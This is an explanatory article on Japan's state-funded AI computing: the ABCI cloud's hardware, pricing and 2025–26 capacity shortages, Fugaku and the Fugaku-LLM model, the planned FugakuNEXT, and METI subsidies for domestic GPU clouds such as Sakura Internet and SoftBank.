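# Japan's AI compute: ABCI, Fugaku and government-subsidised GPU clouds

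## ABCI, the public AI cloud, and how computing power is counted

Japan's government pays for artificial intelligence (AI) computing power in several ways. It owns the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI), a machine that companies and universities rent by the hour. It funds Fugaku, the national supercomputer for science, and the development of its successor, FugakuNEXT. It subsidises private companies that install AI chips in Japan and rent them out over a network, and since 2026 it has also funded Noetra, a company that builds large AI models.

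The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A current AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means repeatedly running text or images through the model, measuring the error and adjusting the parameters to reduce it. Almost all of that work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and most of the multiplications do not depend on each other, so a chip can do them at the same time. A GPU suits this work because it has thousands of arithmetic units that carry out the same step on different numbers at once, while a conventional processor has a few dozen more complex cores that each run varied instructions quickly.

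Two ministries fund the public machines. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) funds ABCI, which belongs to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a research institute whose goals METI sets. The science and education ministry, MEXT, funds Fugaku, which is run by the research institute RIKEN. According to MEXT's *自己点検結果報告書（中間評価用）* (2026), a self-evaluation of the national supercomputer network, the ministry commissions RIKEN and five other bodies to allocate time on Fugaku and on a group of university machines. RIKEN is also developing FugakuNEXT, on the basis of a 2024 report by a MEXT committee. The money for private companies comes from METI, which subsidises GPU clouds under the Economic Security Promotion Act and pays part of the computing bills of Japanese model developers through a programme called GENIAC. METI pays its technology subsidies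 through NEDO, a government agency.

### Units

A machine's speed is measured in flops, the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) it performs per second. A teraflops is 10^12 operations per second, a petaflops 10^15 and an exaflops 10^18. Japanese documents usually write exaflops as EFLOPS.

An exaflops figure is hard to interpret without knowing the precision of the arithmetic. Double precision stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits, single precision uses 32 bits for about seven digits, and half precision uses 16 bits for about three. Simulations of weather or materials generally need double precision because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can be trained at much lower precision, and because shorter numbers need less circuitry and less memory traffic, the same chip can process far more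 of them in a given time. METI counts AI computing power in half precision.

Peak performance is the speed a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit worked on every clock cycle. Real programs run slower because the units have to wait for data from memory or other chips. A measured speed comes from timing a particular program and applies only to that program.

Since 2020, NVIDIA, the American company whose GPUs fill ABCI, has built its data-centre chips so that they can skip two numbers in every group of four if those two are zero, which doubles their speed on paper. NVIDIA lists the H200, the GPU in the present ABCI, at 1,979 teraflops in half precision with this skipping, known as the "sparse" figure. The "dense" figure, without skipping, is half that, about 989 teraflops. Ordinary training does not produce zeros in the required pattern, so the dense figure is the appropriate one.

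### The machine

ABCI began operating in August 2018 at AIST's Kashiwa Center. Under the terms of use (ABCI, 2024), AIST owns the computer and a company, AIST Solutions, sells the service, so outside users contract with the company for time on a state-owned machine. *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024), the operators' description of the system, traces it from a prototype through three generations.

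| System | Start | GPU type (NVIDIA) | GPUs | Half-precision peak (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAIC (prototype) | 2017 | P100 | 400 | 8.6 |
| ABCI 1.0 | 2018 | V100 | 4,352 | 550 |
| ABCI 2.0 (extension only) | 2021 | A100 | 960 | 300 |
| ABCI 3.0 | 2024 | H200 | 6,128 | 6,220 |

ABCI 2.0 added 960 GPUs to the older ones, bringing the whole system's peak to about 850 petaflops. ABCI 3.0 has eleven times the half-precision peak of the 2018 machine with only 41% more GPUs, so most of the gain came from faster chips.

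AIST opened ABCI 3.0 in stages from November 2024 and brought it into full operation in January 2025. It has 766 nodes, each a server with eight H200 GPUs and two Intel processors. Each node has eight 200-gigabit-per-second network adapters, and the network has "full bisection bandwidth", which means any half of the machine can exchange data with the other half at full speed. Large training runs depend on this because GPUs training one model together must combine their results after every step. The machine has 75 petabytes of flash storage.

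All of this fits in a server room of 19 by 24 metres. AIST's *ABCI 3.0*, a short overview, compares it to a basketball court. Water at 32°C from a cooling tower cools the servers. For every watt that reaches the computers, the site uses less than 0.15 watts on cooling and other overheads.

Power is still tight. Takano and colleagues put the electrical capacity at 6 megawatts and the cooling capacity at 5.2. NVIDIA rates an H200 at up to 700 watts, so the GPUs alone can draw 4.3 megawatts, leaving the rest for 1,532 processors, the memory and the network. That may be why the terms for long reservations in ABCI's *Advance Notice* (2026) rule out compensation when the operator slows the chips to keep the system stable ("power capping").

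### What 6.22 exaflops means

The official peak of ABCI 3.0 is 6.22 exaflops in half precision. Multiplying 6,128 GPUs by 989 teraflops gives 6.06 exaflops, which is 0.16 short. The Intel processors would add almost exactly that amount. Each has 48 cores running at 2.1 gigahertz, and Intel rates the matrix unit in each core at 1,024 half-precision operations per clock cycle. The official figure is therefore a dense one and very probably includes the processors. The same GPUs would come to about 12.1 exaflops on NVIDIA's sparse basis.

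The second headline number, the peak of 3.0 exaflops "in single precision" given by Takano and colleagues, is more doubtful. NVIDIA rates an H200 at 67 teraflops in true 32-bit arithmetic, which makes 0.41 exaflops for the machine's 6,128 GPUs. The 3.0 figure fits TF32, a mode that keeps the range of a 32-bit number but cuts its digits to roughly those of half precision before multiplying. NVIDIA's dense TF32 rating is about 495 teraflops per H200, or 3.03 exaflops for the whole machine.

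Their claim that ABCI 3.0 is "7 to 13 times faster" than its predecessor has the same problem. The 7 is sound because it compares half-precision speeds. The 13 comes from the single-precision row, which lists TF32 speeds for the later GPUs but true 32-bit speeds for the 2018 ones, because they have no TF32 mode. If true 32-bit speeds are used for all the GPUs, the gain is a little over four times.

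Measured speeds widen the range of figures further. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, times how fast a machine solves a large system of linear equations in double precision. AIST reports 145.1 petaflops for ABCI 3.0, which ranked it 15th in the world in June 2025. According to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps notes on large systems, the run took 33 minutes and used only 416 of the 766 nodes. Each GPU sustained 43.6 teraflops, or 65% of the H200's double-precision peak. Dividing the result by the full machine's double-precision peak of 415 petaflops gives only 35%, because that peak includes the nodes the run did not use.

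| Figure for ABCI 3.0 | Exaflops | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Half-precision peak, sparse | 12.1 | Calculated from NVIDIA's rating, GPUs only |
| Half-precision peak, dense | 6.22 | Official |
| "Single-precision" peak | 3.0 | Official; fits TF32 |
| HPL-MxP | 2.363 | Measured: equations solved mostly in low precision, then corrected |
| Double-precision peak | 0.415 | Official |
| True single-precision peak | 0.41 | Calculated from NVIDIA's rating, GPUs only |
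| TOP500 | 0.145 | Measured on 416 nodes, double precision |
| HPCG | 0.0024 | Measured: a task that memory speed limits |

The figures in the table are all correct, but the largest is about 5,000 times the smallest. The choice of measure also changes how Japan's machines rank. ABCI 3.0 came second in Japan on the TOP500, behind Fugaku, but first in Japan on HPL-MxP, which is closer to AI work. For AI training, the dense half-precision peak is the best starting point, provided it is then adjusted for the share that a real run achieves.

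### From exaflops to a trained model

Two rules of thumb turn a machine's speed into a training time. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. For each token the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which accounts for two of the six. Working backwards from the error to the correction for each parameter takes about twice as much again. The running time is then

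time ≈ operations ÷ (peak × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of peak that the run sustains. For large, well-tuned runs 40% is a reasonable assumption.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches that level after training on about 17 trillion tokens. At 40% utilisation, ABCI 3.0 sustains about 2.5 exaflops, so the whole machine would need 4 million seconds, or about 46 days, for such a run. The same calculation with the sparse peak gives 24 days, and taking the TOP500 speed as the sustained rate gives more than two years.

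Most Japanese projects have needed far less computing power. The best-known models trained on ABCI are PLaMo, from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, and Swallow, from AIST and what is now the Institute of Science Tokyo. The Swallow team used continual pre-training, which means training an existing model further on Japanese text, so it needed computing power only for the added tokens. Running 100 billion extra tokens through a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10^22 operations. All of ABCI 3.0 could do this in less than five hours, and the previous generation's 960 A100s in about four days. This method produces a model with good Japanese using relatively little computing power, but it depends on someone else's much larger training run.

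### Renting it, and what it costs

Users can take part of a node instead of a whole one. The scheduling software can split a node into eight slices with one GPU each and two with none. A small experiment can therefore run on one H200, while a large job spans many whole nodes.

Users pay for ABCI with prepaid points. In the archived price list for fiscal 2024 (Japan's fiscal year runs from April to March), a point costs 220 yen and the smallest purchase is 1,000 points. One GPU costs 1.5 points, or 330 yen, an hour. A whole node costs 7.5 points an hour, which works out at 206 yen per GPU for users who can fill it. Reserving a node in advance costs 270 points a day, 50% more than the ordinary rate. The reservation price was still 270 points in the notice for fiscal 2026. Unused points expire at the end of March.

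METI's initial investment in ABCI 3.0 was 36 billion yen (232 million dollars), according to the OECD's *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies. That is about 5.9 million yen per GPU, including network and storage. Renting out every node all year at the ordinary 2024 rate would bring in about 11 billion yen. Spread over five years, the hardware costs 7.2 billion yen a year, which would leave nearly 4 billion for electricity, staff and upkeep.

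On paper, then, the list prices are not far below cost, and the state mainly contributes by providing the capital and bearing the risk of idle machines. Actual income is probably lower than the list prices imply, because AIST and AIST Solutions can waive the fee for projects they approve. In fiscal 2025, AIST received 9.35 billion yen from all its shared facilities and equipment, and about three quarters of its funds came from government operating grants.

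According to the OECD entry, ABCI has had about 3,000 users from industry, universities and government since 2018. The entry also lists more than 60 projects on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) and related work by May 2025. Smaller projects on ABCI's 2025 list include a training scheme in which 20 young researchers used the machine for tasks such as removing clouds from satellite images and turning scripts into manga storyboards.

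### A full machine and a changing role

By the summer of 2025, half a year after the upgrade, ABCI 3.0 had more customers than it could serve. In an August notice, ABCI (2025) attributed the excess demand mainly to the public sector. Because users buy points in advance, the operators risked selling more computing time than the machine could deliver before the points expired. From 21 August they limited new groups to 2,000 points, enough for about 11 days on a single node, and refused extra points to existing groups that had not used half of theirs. On 30 September they stopped selling points for the remaining six months of the fiscal year, and in the closing notice ABCI (2025) referred users to domestic GPU cloud companies.

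The shortage also affected AIST's own staff. An AIST group building AI models for medical diagnosis could not buy additional points and ran no new experiments that year, according to ABCI's project summary *汎用・準汎用学習済み診断支援モデルの構築*.

By November 2024, ABCI's operators, Takano and colleagues, had already written that commercial providers in Japan were growing with government funding and that "the role of ABCI must be shifted". They wanted it to focus on difficult research that meets national needs, such as "sovereign AI" (AI that a country can develop and control itself), and on helping start-ups. To support this, they proposed relaxing the limits on how many nodes a job could use and how long a reservation could last.

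The events of 2025 only partly fit this argument. Public-sector work came to dominate, and overflow went to the commercial clouds. But the growth of those clouds had not eased demand for ABCI, which was fully booked and therefore poorly suited to start-ups that arrived late in the year.

In 2026 the operators further favoured large users with a new Frontier AI Development Support Program, which takes 15% off the reservation price for projects that reserve at least 32 nodes for at least 90 days. The smallest qualifying booking costs about 661,000 points, or about 145 million yen if a point still costs 220 yen. By the two rules above, that booking provides about 8 × 10^23 operations, enough to train a 30-billion-parameter model on more than 4 trillion tokens. A run of 10^25 operations would need about 130 nodes, a sixth of the machine, for the programme's maximum of nine months.

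Everyone else again had only part of the year to buy points. Service for the year began on 30 April, at first only for existing users and with a ceiling on points (ABCI, 2026). New groups could apply from 30 June. On 30 October, ABCI announced that sales of points for fiscal 2026 were ending (ABCI, 2026).

That page lists no upgrade or successor up to November 2026. AIST's plan for fiscal 2026 keeps ABCI as its base for research on generative AI. AIST has also opened ABCI-Q, a separate machine that combines GPUs with quantum computers for research on linking the two. AIST rates it at 2.1 exaflops in half precision. ABCI's earlier upgrades came just under three and just under four years apart, so if that pattern holds, the next would come in late 2027 or 2028. A much larger machine at Kashiwa would first need a bigger power supply.

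## Fugaku, the language model trained on it, and its successor FugakuNEXT

Fugaku is Japan's flagship supercomputer and the largest machine the state provides for scientific simulation. RIKEN developed it with Fujitsu and runs it in Kobe. It entered full service in March 2021, according to Xinhua's *Unauthorized access detected on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer* (2026).

A simulation typically divides a physical system, such as the atmosphere or a flame, into a very large number of small cells. The computer calculates how each cell changes over a short time step, given the state of its neighbours, then repeats the calculation, often millions of times. *Digital transformation of droplet/aerosol infection risk assessment realized on "Fugaku"* (2021) used Fugaku to assess the risk of catching Covid-19 from airborne droplets. Other groups have used it to simulate brains and galaxies.

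This work uses a computer differently from AI training. In most simulations, the processor fetches a cell's values from memory, does a few operations on them and moves on, so memory speed limits how fast the simulation runs. Training uses each number it fetches hundreds of times, so its speed depends much more on how fast the processor does arithmetic. Training also doesn't need the double precision that most simulations need.

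### A machine without GPUs

Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, each with a single processor, Fujitsu's A64FX, and no GPU. The A64FX has 48 cores for calculation and 32 gigabytes of fast memory in the same package. *CORTEX* (2024), which describes a brain simulator built for Fugaku, gives the chip's speed as 3.07 teraflops in double precision, twice that in single and four times that in half. Its memory can deliver 1,024 gigabytes a second, or one double-precision number for every 24 operations the chip can perform, compared with one for roughly every 110 on the H200 GPUs in ABCI 3.0.

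| | Fugaku | ABCI 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main processors | 158,976 CPUs | 6,128 GPUs |
| Double-precision peak (petaflops) | 537 | 415 |
| TOP500 test (petaflops) | 442 | 145, on just over half the nodes |
| HPCG, limited by memory speed (petaflops) | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| Half-precision peak (petaflops) | about 2,100 | 6,220 |

Fugaku's peak speeds come from *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), and the measured speeds come from the HPCG ranking. Fugaku is nearly seven times as fast as ABCI 3.0 on HPCG, a memory-bound test. Its peak speed in the arithmetic that matters for AI is a third of ABCI 3.0's, though it has 26 times as many chips.

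Fugaku took first place on the TOP500 in June 2020 and held it for four consecutive lists. It also led three other rankings over the same period, according to JCN Newswire's *Japan's Fugaku Retains Title as World's Fastest Supercomputer for Fourth Consecutive Terms* (2021). The American machine Frontier overtook it in May 2022, and by November 2025 Fugaku was seventh, according to RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025). A new Chinese machine, LineShine, entered at the top in June 2026, and the top ten did not change that November. A Korean machine with 343 petaflops came twelfth on the November list, so Fugaku must now be between eighth and eleventh. Fugaku has fallen less on the HPCG ranking, where it was still third in June 2026, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

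Fugaku has been shut down since 16 November 2026, when RIKEN announced that an intruder had got into the machine's operating systems. The intruder may have taken the details of up to 4,222 Fugaku users, along with research data and private access keys. RIKEN has since told a MEXT committee that the intruder got in through a combination of settings, not a flaw in the software. As of 5 December, RIKEN had set no date for a restart.

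### Fugaku-LLM

In May 2023 a group of Japanese universities and companies set out to train a language model on Fugaku, and in May 2024 they released Fugaku-LLM. The partners were the Tokyo Institute of Technology (now part of the Institute of Science Tokyo), Tohoku University, Nagoya University, RIKEN, Fujitsu, the internet company CyberAgent and the start-up Kotoba Technologies. In their announcement, they said they had used Fugaku because GPUs were scarce worldwide and because a model trained on Fujitsu's processors would show what Japanese chip technology could do.

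The model has 13 billion parameters. The team trained it from scratch on about 380 billion tokens, some 60% of them Japanese, using 13,824 nodes, or 9% of Fugaku.

Memory was one obstacle. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter itself, its gradient and some running averages. This model therefore needed 208 gigabytes, before counting any intermediate results, but a Fugaku node has only 32. Each copy of the model had to be spread over at least seven nodes, whereas two H200 GPUs could hold it. The team adapted Megatron-DeepSpeed, a framework written for GPU clusters, and combined three ways of dividing the work: giving different text to different groups of nodes, splitting the model's layers among nodes, and splitting the multiplications inside a layer.

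They also rewrote the library that multiplies matrices on the A64FX, which made multiplication six times faster. The other bottleneck was the network. Fugaku's links join each node to its neighbours in a six-dimensional grid, which suits simulations, where a cell mostly needs data from the cells next to it. But training requires sums over thousands of nodes after every step. The team made communication three times faster by reorganising how those sums travel through the grid.

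Fugaku-LLM averaged 5.5 on the Japanese MT-Bench, in which a stronger model scores answers to open-ended questions out of 10. It scored 9.18 on the humanities and social science questions. The partners called the average the best among open models trained in Japan on the developers' own data, a comparison that excluded continually pre-trained models such as Swallow.

The training run took about 3 × 10^22 operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. At 40% utilisation, ABCI 3.0 could do that in 3.3 hours. The 960 A100s that ABCI had at the time are a fairer comparison, and they would have needed about three days at the same utilisation. The 13,824 Fugaku nodes have a combined half-precision peak of 170 petaflops, about the same as 172 H200s, which fill 22 of ABCI 3.0's 766 nodes. Even running constantly at that peak, the Fugaku nodes would have needed two days.

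Fugaku also compares poorly on cost. At ABCI's 2024 list price, 3.3 hours of the whole machine costs about 4.2 million yen. Fugaku costs about 14 billion yen to run in fiscal 2026, according to 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), which cites Nikkei Asia. That is about 10 yen per node per hour, or 3.3 million yen a day for the nodes in question. A two-day run at 100% of peak, which is unattainable, would therefore cost 6.7 million yen in electricity and upkeep, and a run at 40% of peak would cost about 17 million. These figures exclude the cost of building the machine.

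Fugaku-LLM showed that a language model of useful size can be trained without GPUs, on processors designed in Japan. Its developers also had full control of what went into it, which a team that builds on a foreign model never has. Outsiders know less about the training data, because much of the Japanese text came from CyberAgent's own collection. The project did not show that training on such processors is a sensible way to get a good model. Meta's Llama 2, released ten months earlier, came in a version of the same size trained on 2 trillion tokens, five times as many.

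The partners released the model online for anyone to download and allowed commercial use. SambaNova, an American chip company, added it to its collection of models that month. But the approach was not widely adopted, even by its developers. Rio Yokota, the Tokyo professor who led the work, also helps lead the Swallow project, which trains on GPUs.

### What "600 exaflops" means for FugakuNEXT

Fugaku's successor, code-named FugakuNEXT, will have GPUs. In June 2025 RIKEN contracted Fujitsu to design the overall system and the processors, and that August it brought in NVIDIA for the GPUs. The machine is due to start operating in Kobe around 2030 and draw no more than about 40 megawatts, the same limit as for Fugaku. Each node in the basic design has two Fujitsu processors, called MONAKA-X, and four NVIDIA GPUs. The machine may have more than 3,400 nodes and about 15,000 GPUs, according to plans.

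Tom's Hardware puts FugakuNEXT's development budget at over 110 billion yen (740 million dollars). If that had to cover the whole machine, it would come to about 7.3 million yen per GPU, including processors, network and storage. ABCI 3.0 cost 5.9 million yen per GPU on the same basis, with chips several generations older. Either the machine will cost more than this budget or NVIDIA will have to sell its GPUs cheaply.

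When RIKEN (2025) announced the partnership, it promised more than 600 exaflops and the world's first "Zetta-scale" supercomputer for science. The term is generous, since a zettaflops is 1,000 exaflops. The 600-exaflops figure also assumes sparse computation and 8-bit arithmetic, whereas METI's figures are for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Target for FugakuNEXT | Exaflops |
|---|---|
| 8-bit peak, sparse (the headline) | 600 |
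| 8-bit peak, dense | 300 |
| 16-bit peak, dense | 150 |
| Speed on real AI work | 50 or more |
| Double-precision peak | about 3 |

FugakuNEXT's comparable figure to ABCI 3.0's 6.22 exaflops is 150 exaflops, about 24 times as much. At a sustained 50 exaflops, it would complete a training run of 10^25 operations in a little over two days, while ABCI 3.0 would need 46. Developers increasingly train in 8-bit arithmetic, so the 300-exaflop figure is also relevant to training.

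The gain for traditional simulation is far smaller. Three exaflops in double precision is five to six times Fugaku's peak, which fits RIKEN's promise of "more than a fivefold improvement" in hardware.

### Where a hundredfold speed-up would come from

RIKEN wants programs to run up to 100 times faster on FugakuNEXT than on Fugaku. Hardware is meant to contribute a factor of five and software a further factor of 10 to 20, for a combined speedup of 50 to 100 times. In the step from the previous flagship, the K computer, to Fugaku, hardware contributed a factor of about 40 and software about three. Chips no longer improve fast enough to repeat that hardware gain within the same power limit.

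Part of the software gain is to come from using the GPUs' low-precision units for high-precision work. In the Ozaki scheme, a program splits each double-precision number into several shorter pieces, multiplies the pieces on the low-precision units and adds up the results to recover double-precision accuracy. This takes many more operations, but FugakuNEXT should be able to do about 100 times as many per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in double precision, so the scheme could still be faster.

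The rest depends on replacing parts of a simulation with AI. A "surrogate model" is a neural network trained on the results of detailed simulations to predict such results without calculating every step. Fugaku already runs simulations that use surrogates. The simulation in *The First Star-by-star N-body/Hydrodynamics Simulation of Our Galaxy* (2025) ran on up to 152,064 of Fugaku's nodes and used a surrogate for the gas around exploding stars, because explosions change so quickly that calculating them directly would require very short time steps.

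A surrogate can be wrong, though, especially in conditions unlike those it was trained on, and getting an approximate answer faster is not equivalent to getting an exact one faster. Some programs also have no part that a network can replace. RIKEN's *Basic Design Technical Report for the New Flagship System "FugakuNEXT"* (2026) accordingly sets separate speedup targets: 5 to 10 times or more for existing simulation programs, and "tens of times" where simulation and AI work together. Researchers who bring their present code to Kobe in 2030 should expect the lower range.

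### Domestic processors or NVIDIA GPUs

FugakuNEXT would be the first Japanese flagship supercomputer to use GPUs. Under the project's targets, chips from a foreign supplier, NVIDIA, would provide about 98% of its arithmetic performance in both double and half precision. Fujitsu announced its contract under the heading "Made-in-Japan CPU technology", while RIKEN's slogan for the whole machine is "Made with Japan".

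RIKEN chose the accelerator for FugakuNEXT mostly for software reasons. It wanted one that was easy to program, had an open software ecosystem, and was already widely available, so that researchers could move their code before the machine exists. It also wanted one with a record of use in large supercomputers. Those conditions nearly rule out a new domestic accelerator. Few scientists have ever written code for Japanese accelerators such as Preferred Networks' MN-Core chips. Fugaku-LLM is further evidence for choosing an established accelerator, since its team had to rebuild tools that GPU users can download.

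One argument for domestic chips is supply, because Japan will depend on one American company for the hardware, its price and its delivery date, in a market where cloud companies buy far more. RIKEN argues that the project will still secure "national sovereignty" in AI and computing and make Japan harder to do without in the chip industry. Harris's article for NVIDIA, *RIKEN, Japan's Leading Science Institute, Taps Fujitsu and NVIDIA*, also uses the phrase "sovereign infrastructure". Sovereignty here can only mean owning and operating the machine, because Japan could not replace its main component. Fugaku also relied on a foreign company, since TSMC of Taiwan made its A64FX chips, which Fujitsu designed.

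LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the TOP500, is now a strong counterexample. 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that it has no GPUs because its operators could not buy American ones under US export controls. Dividing its 2.198 exaflops by its roughly 45,000 processors gives about 48 teraflops each. On the same test, the H200s in ABCI 3.0 reached 43.6 teraflops each, and Fugaku's A64FX reached 2.8. A processor with its own circuits for multiplying matrices can therefore match a recent GPU in double precision, but these figures don't show whether it can do so in AI training.

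MONAKA-X will have such circuits too, and RIKEN intends to keep the domestic half of the machine useful. Programs compiled for Fugaku are generally meant to run on the new processor without recompiling. Fujitsu plans to make the chip on a 1.4-nanometre process and to sell it for data centres as well. Its predecessor, MONAKA, is not due until 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), so the schedule leaves little slack.

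### What is still open

RIKEN and its partners finished the basic design of FugakuNEXT in February 2026. They settled the specification of the processor and its link to the GPUs. For the link, they favour NVIDIA's NVLink-C2C, a fast connection that gives both chips a consistent view of the same data. RIKEN still has to choose the type of GPU memory by the end of 2026, the GPU's computing specification by mid-2027 and the networks by the end of 2027.

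One open network question is whether to connect the GPUs in groups of four or 72. Larger groups help when a big AI model has to be spread over many chips, while groups of four allow simpler racks. RIKEN also has to decide how much of each GPU to devote to matrix arithmetic, which AI needs, and how much to the general arithmetic that many simulations need. Until it decides on that split, the 600 exaflops figure is only a target.

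In the meantime, RIKEN's computing centre, which MEXT funds, has bought current NVIDIA machines. Two of them, RIKYU and ROQUO, were running by July 2026. RIKYU is for AI in science, including the development of open foundation models, and ROQUO is for work that combines GPUs with quantum computers. When NVIDIA announced the pair in November 2025, it said RIKYU would have 1,600 Blackwell GPUs and ROQUO 540. At about 2.5 petaflops per chip in dense half precision, RIKYU would have a peak of about 4 exaflops, two thirds of ABCI 3.0's and nearly twice Fugaku's.

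Both link their GPUs in groups of four, one of two layouts under consideration for FugakuNEXT, so researchers can use them to adapt their programs years before FugakuNEXT arrives, though few had started by the autumn. The November break-in also exposed data from RIKYU, and 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026) reports that at most 375 of its users were affected, less than a tenth of the number for Fugaku.

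## Subsidies for commercial GPU clouds: Sakura Internet, KDDI, SoftBank and others

When ABCI ran out of capacity in 2025, its operators sent customers to domestic GPU clouds, several of which METI had paid to expand. In 2024 the ministry promised six companies a total of up to 114.6 billion yen, more than three times its initial investment in ABCI 3.0. The companies own the machines, set the prices and bear any losses.

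### METI's case for domestic clouds

The Economic Security Promotion Act lets the government designate "specified critical products" and subsidise companies that secure their supply. The government added "cloud programs" to the list, which also includes antibiotics and fertiliser. A company submits a supply plan to METI. If METI approves the plan, the company applies to NEDO, which checks the costs and pays the subsidy.

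According to METI's *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024), companies based in Japan hold about 30% of the domestic market for basic cloud services, the general computing and storage on which other software runs. METI argues that if Japan cannot develop such services itself, it may have to run even systems that handle critical information on foreign clouds. It adds that generative AI could take over a wide range of creative work, so an interruption in its supply could do enormous harm. METI concludes that Japan needs computing capacity at home.

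The 30% figure covers all cloud services, of which GPU rental is one part. The conclusion also doesn't settle who should own the capacity, since Amazon and Microsoft run data centres in Japan too. *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* (秋元, 2025), a METI briefing, gives further reasons for building in Japan: faster responses, data security, foreign investment and a smaller "digital deficit". In 2024 Japan paid 6.7 trillion yen more for foreign digital services than it earned from selling its own abroad. A foreign company's data centre in Osaka would also provide fast responses and investment, so only the deficit and the question of control are reasons to require a Japanese operator.

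Japanese clouds protect their customers if a foreign cloud company withdraws its service or raises its prices, but they still depend on NVIDIA chips. If chip exports stopped, the GPUs already in Japan would keep working, but the clouds could not expand or replace them. Using domestic clouds also saves Japan less than the reduction in its digital deficit suggests, because that deficit counts foreign cloud subscriptions but not imported GPUs.

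METI's closest response to the dependence on NVIDIA is its support for a Japanese chip. Its *生成AI開発力強化に向けた取組について* (2024) describes a project in which Preferred Networks and the internet company IIJ are developing a successor to the MN-Core 2 accelerator, with a target date of 2026. However, METI justifies the project by the electricity it could save, and the subsidised clouds have kept buying NVIDIA GPUs.

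### The rules

According to METI's notes for applicants, an applicant in 2024 could qualify with at least 0.75 exaflops in service by September 2025 or at least 7.5 exaflops by March 2028. Reaching 0.75 exaflops takes about 760 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. Both thresholds are peak figures for dense half-precision computation, as is ABCI 3.0's 6.22 exaflops.

Applicants also had to plan for at least 100 users, manage the service from Japan and charge less than the market price. They could keep some of the capacity for themselves. METI asked on the application form how much they would offer to outsiders and for how long, and it favoured plans that offered outside developers more.

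The subsidy covers up to half of eligible costs for companies with no more than 2,000 employees and up to a third for larger ones. Eligible costs include buildings, servers, maintenance, staff and electricity, but METI counts at most 7.7 billion yen of these costs per exaflops. A smaller company can therefore receive at most 3.85 billion yen per exaflops, and a larger one about 2.57 billion.

Sakura Internet, the largest recipient, has published enough about its purchases to compare them with that cap. In October 2024 it ordered 1,072 H200 GPUs for 8.43 billion yen, or about 8 billion yen per exaflops, so the hardware alone cost more than METI would count. It paid 13.5 billion yen for about 1,100 newer B200s and related equipment. NVIDIA rates a B200 at about 2.25 petaflops in dense half precision, so this batch cost 5.5 billion yen per exaflops. The lower price left room under the cap for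 part of the data centre's cost, and gave companies a reason to wait for newer chips.

The rules allowed for such waiting. A company could include chips that their maker had not yet announced, and METI credited them with a multiple of a current chip's performance:

| Expected announcement | Performance credited, relative to a current chip |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2024 | 150% |
| 2025 | 200% |
| 2026 | 250% |
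| 2027 | 300% |

A plan for 7.5 exaflops could therefore consist of about 2,500 chips due for announcement in 2027, each counted as three H100s. This makes the exaflops in the approved plans partly estimates, which may be too low or too high. A company that applied before NVIDIA announced the B200 in March 2024 would have counted it as 1.5 H100s, but its half-precision peak is about 2.3 times an H100's. Later chips may be slower at half precision than their assumed multiple implies, because NVIDIA now puts much of each generation's improvement into 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which METI doesn't count.

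### The six awards

METI approved five plans in April 2024 and SoftBank's in May. The last column below is inferred from the cap by dividing each award by the subsidy rate and then by 7.7 billion yen.

| Company | Maximum award (billion yen) | Subsidy rate | Implied minimum (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | 50.1 | Half | 13.0 |
| SoftBank | 42.1 | One third | 16.4 |
| KDDI | 10.24 | One third (from its size) | 4.0 |
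| Highreso | 7.7 | Half (assumed) | 2.0 |
| RUTILEA | 2.56 | One third (assumed) | 1.0 |
| GMO Internet Group | 1.93 | One third (assumed) | 0.75 |

Sakura's award of 50.1 billion yen covers half of its eligible costs, which therefore total 100.2 billion yen. At no more than 7.7 billion yen per exaflops, Sakura must have planned at least 13 exaflops, twice the capacity of ABCI 3.0. That would take about 13,000 H100s or 5,800 B200s.

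The results for the smaller companies are round numbers, which suggests that METI calculated their subsidies by multiplying the planned exaflops by the cap and the rate. The rates for RUTILEA and GMO are guesses, chosen because a half rate would put both below the 0.75-exaflops threshold. The Asia Business Daily's *One-Third Support for AI Supercomputer Development Costs*, citing Nikkei, gives SoftBank's rate and says the company would use the machine for its own AI models as well as for rental.

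The awards took up 98% of the 116.6 billion yen set aside in the government's supplementary budget for fiscal 2023. METI had already supported five projects from the previous year's budget, including Sakura's plan of about 13 billion yen. In November 2025, 秋元 still named only those two budgets as funding approved plans.

### What the companies have installed

METI's target is 60 exaflops by March 2028. At the end of March 2025 the approved plans had produced about 9.8, according to 秋元. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because in 2024 METI expected to reach 60 with the help of ABCI's expansion, whereas the 9.8 seems to cover only the companies.

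The companies have added a good deal since then:

- Sakura had installed about 2,840 H100s, 1,072 H200s and 1,500 B200s by February 2026. Their combined peak is about 7.2 exaflops, more than ABCI 3.0's.
- SoftBank completed an installation of more than 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200, in July 2025. At the B200's speed that is about 9 exaflops.
- KDDI planned to open a data centre in a former Sharp plant in Sakai, near Osaka, in fiscal 2025. It chose NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which links GPUs in groups of 72.
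- GMO decided in May 2025 to add more H200s.
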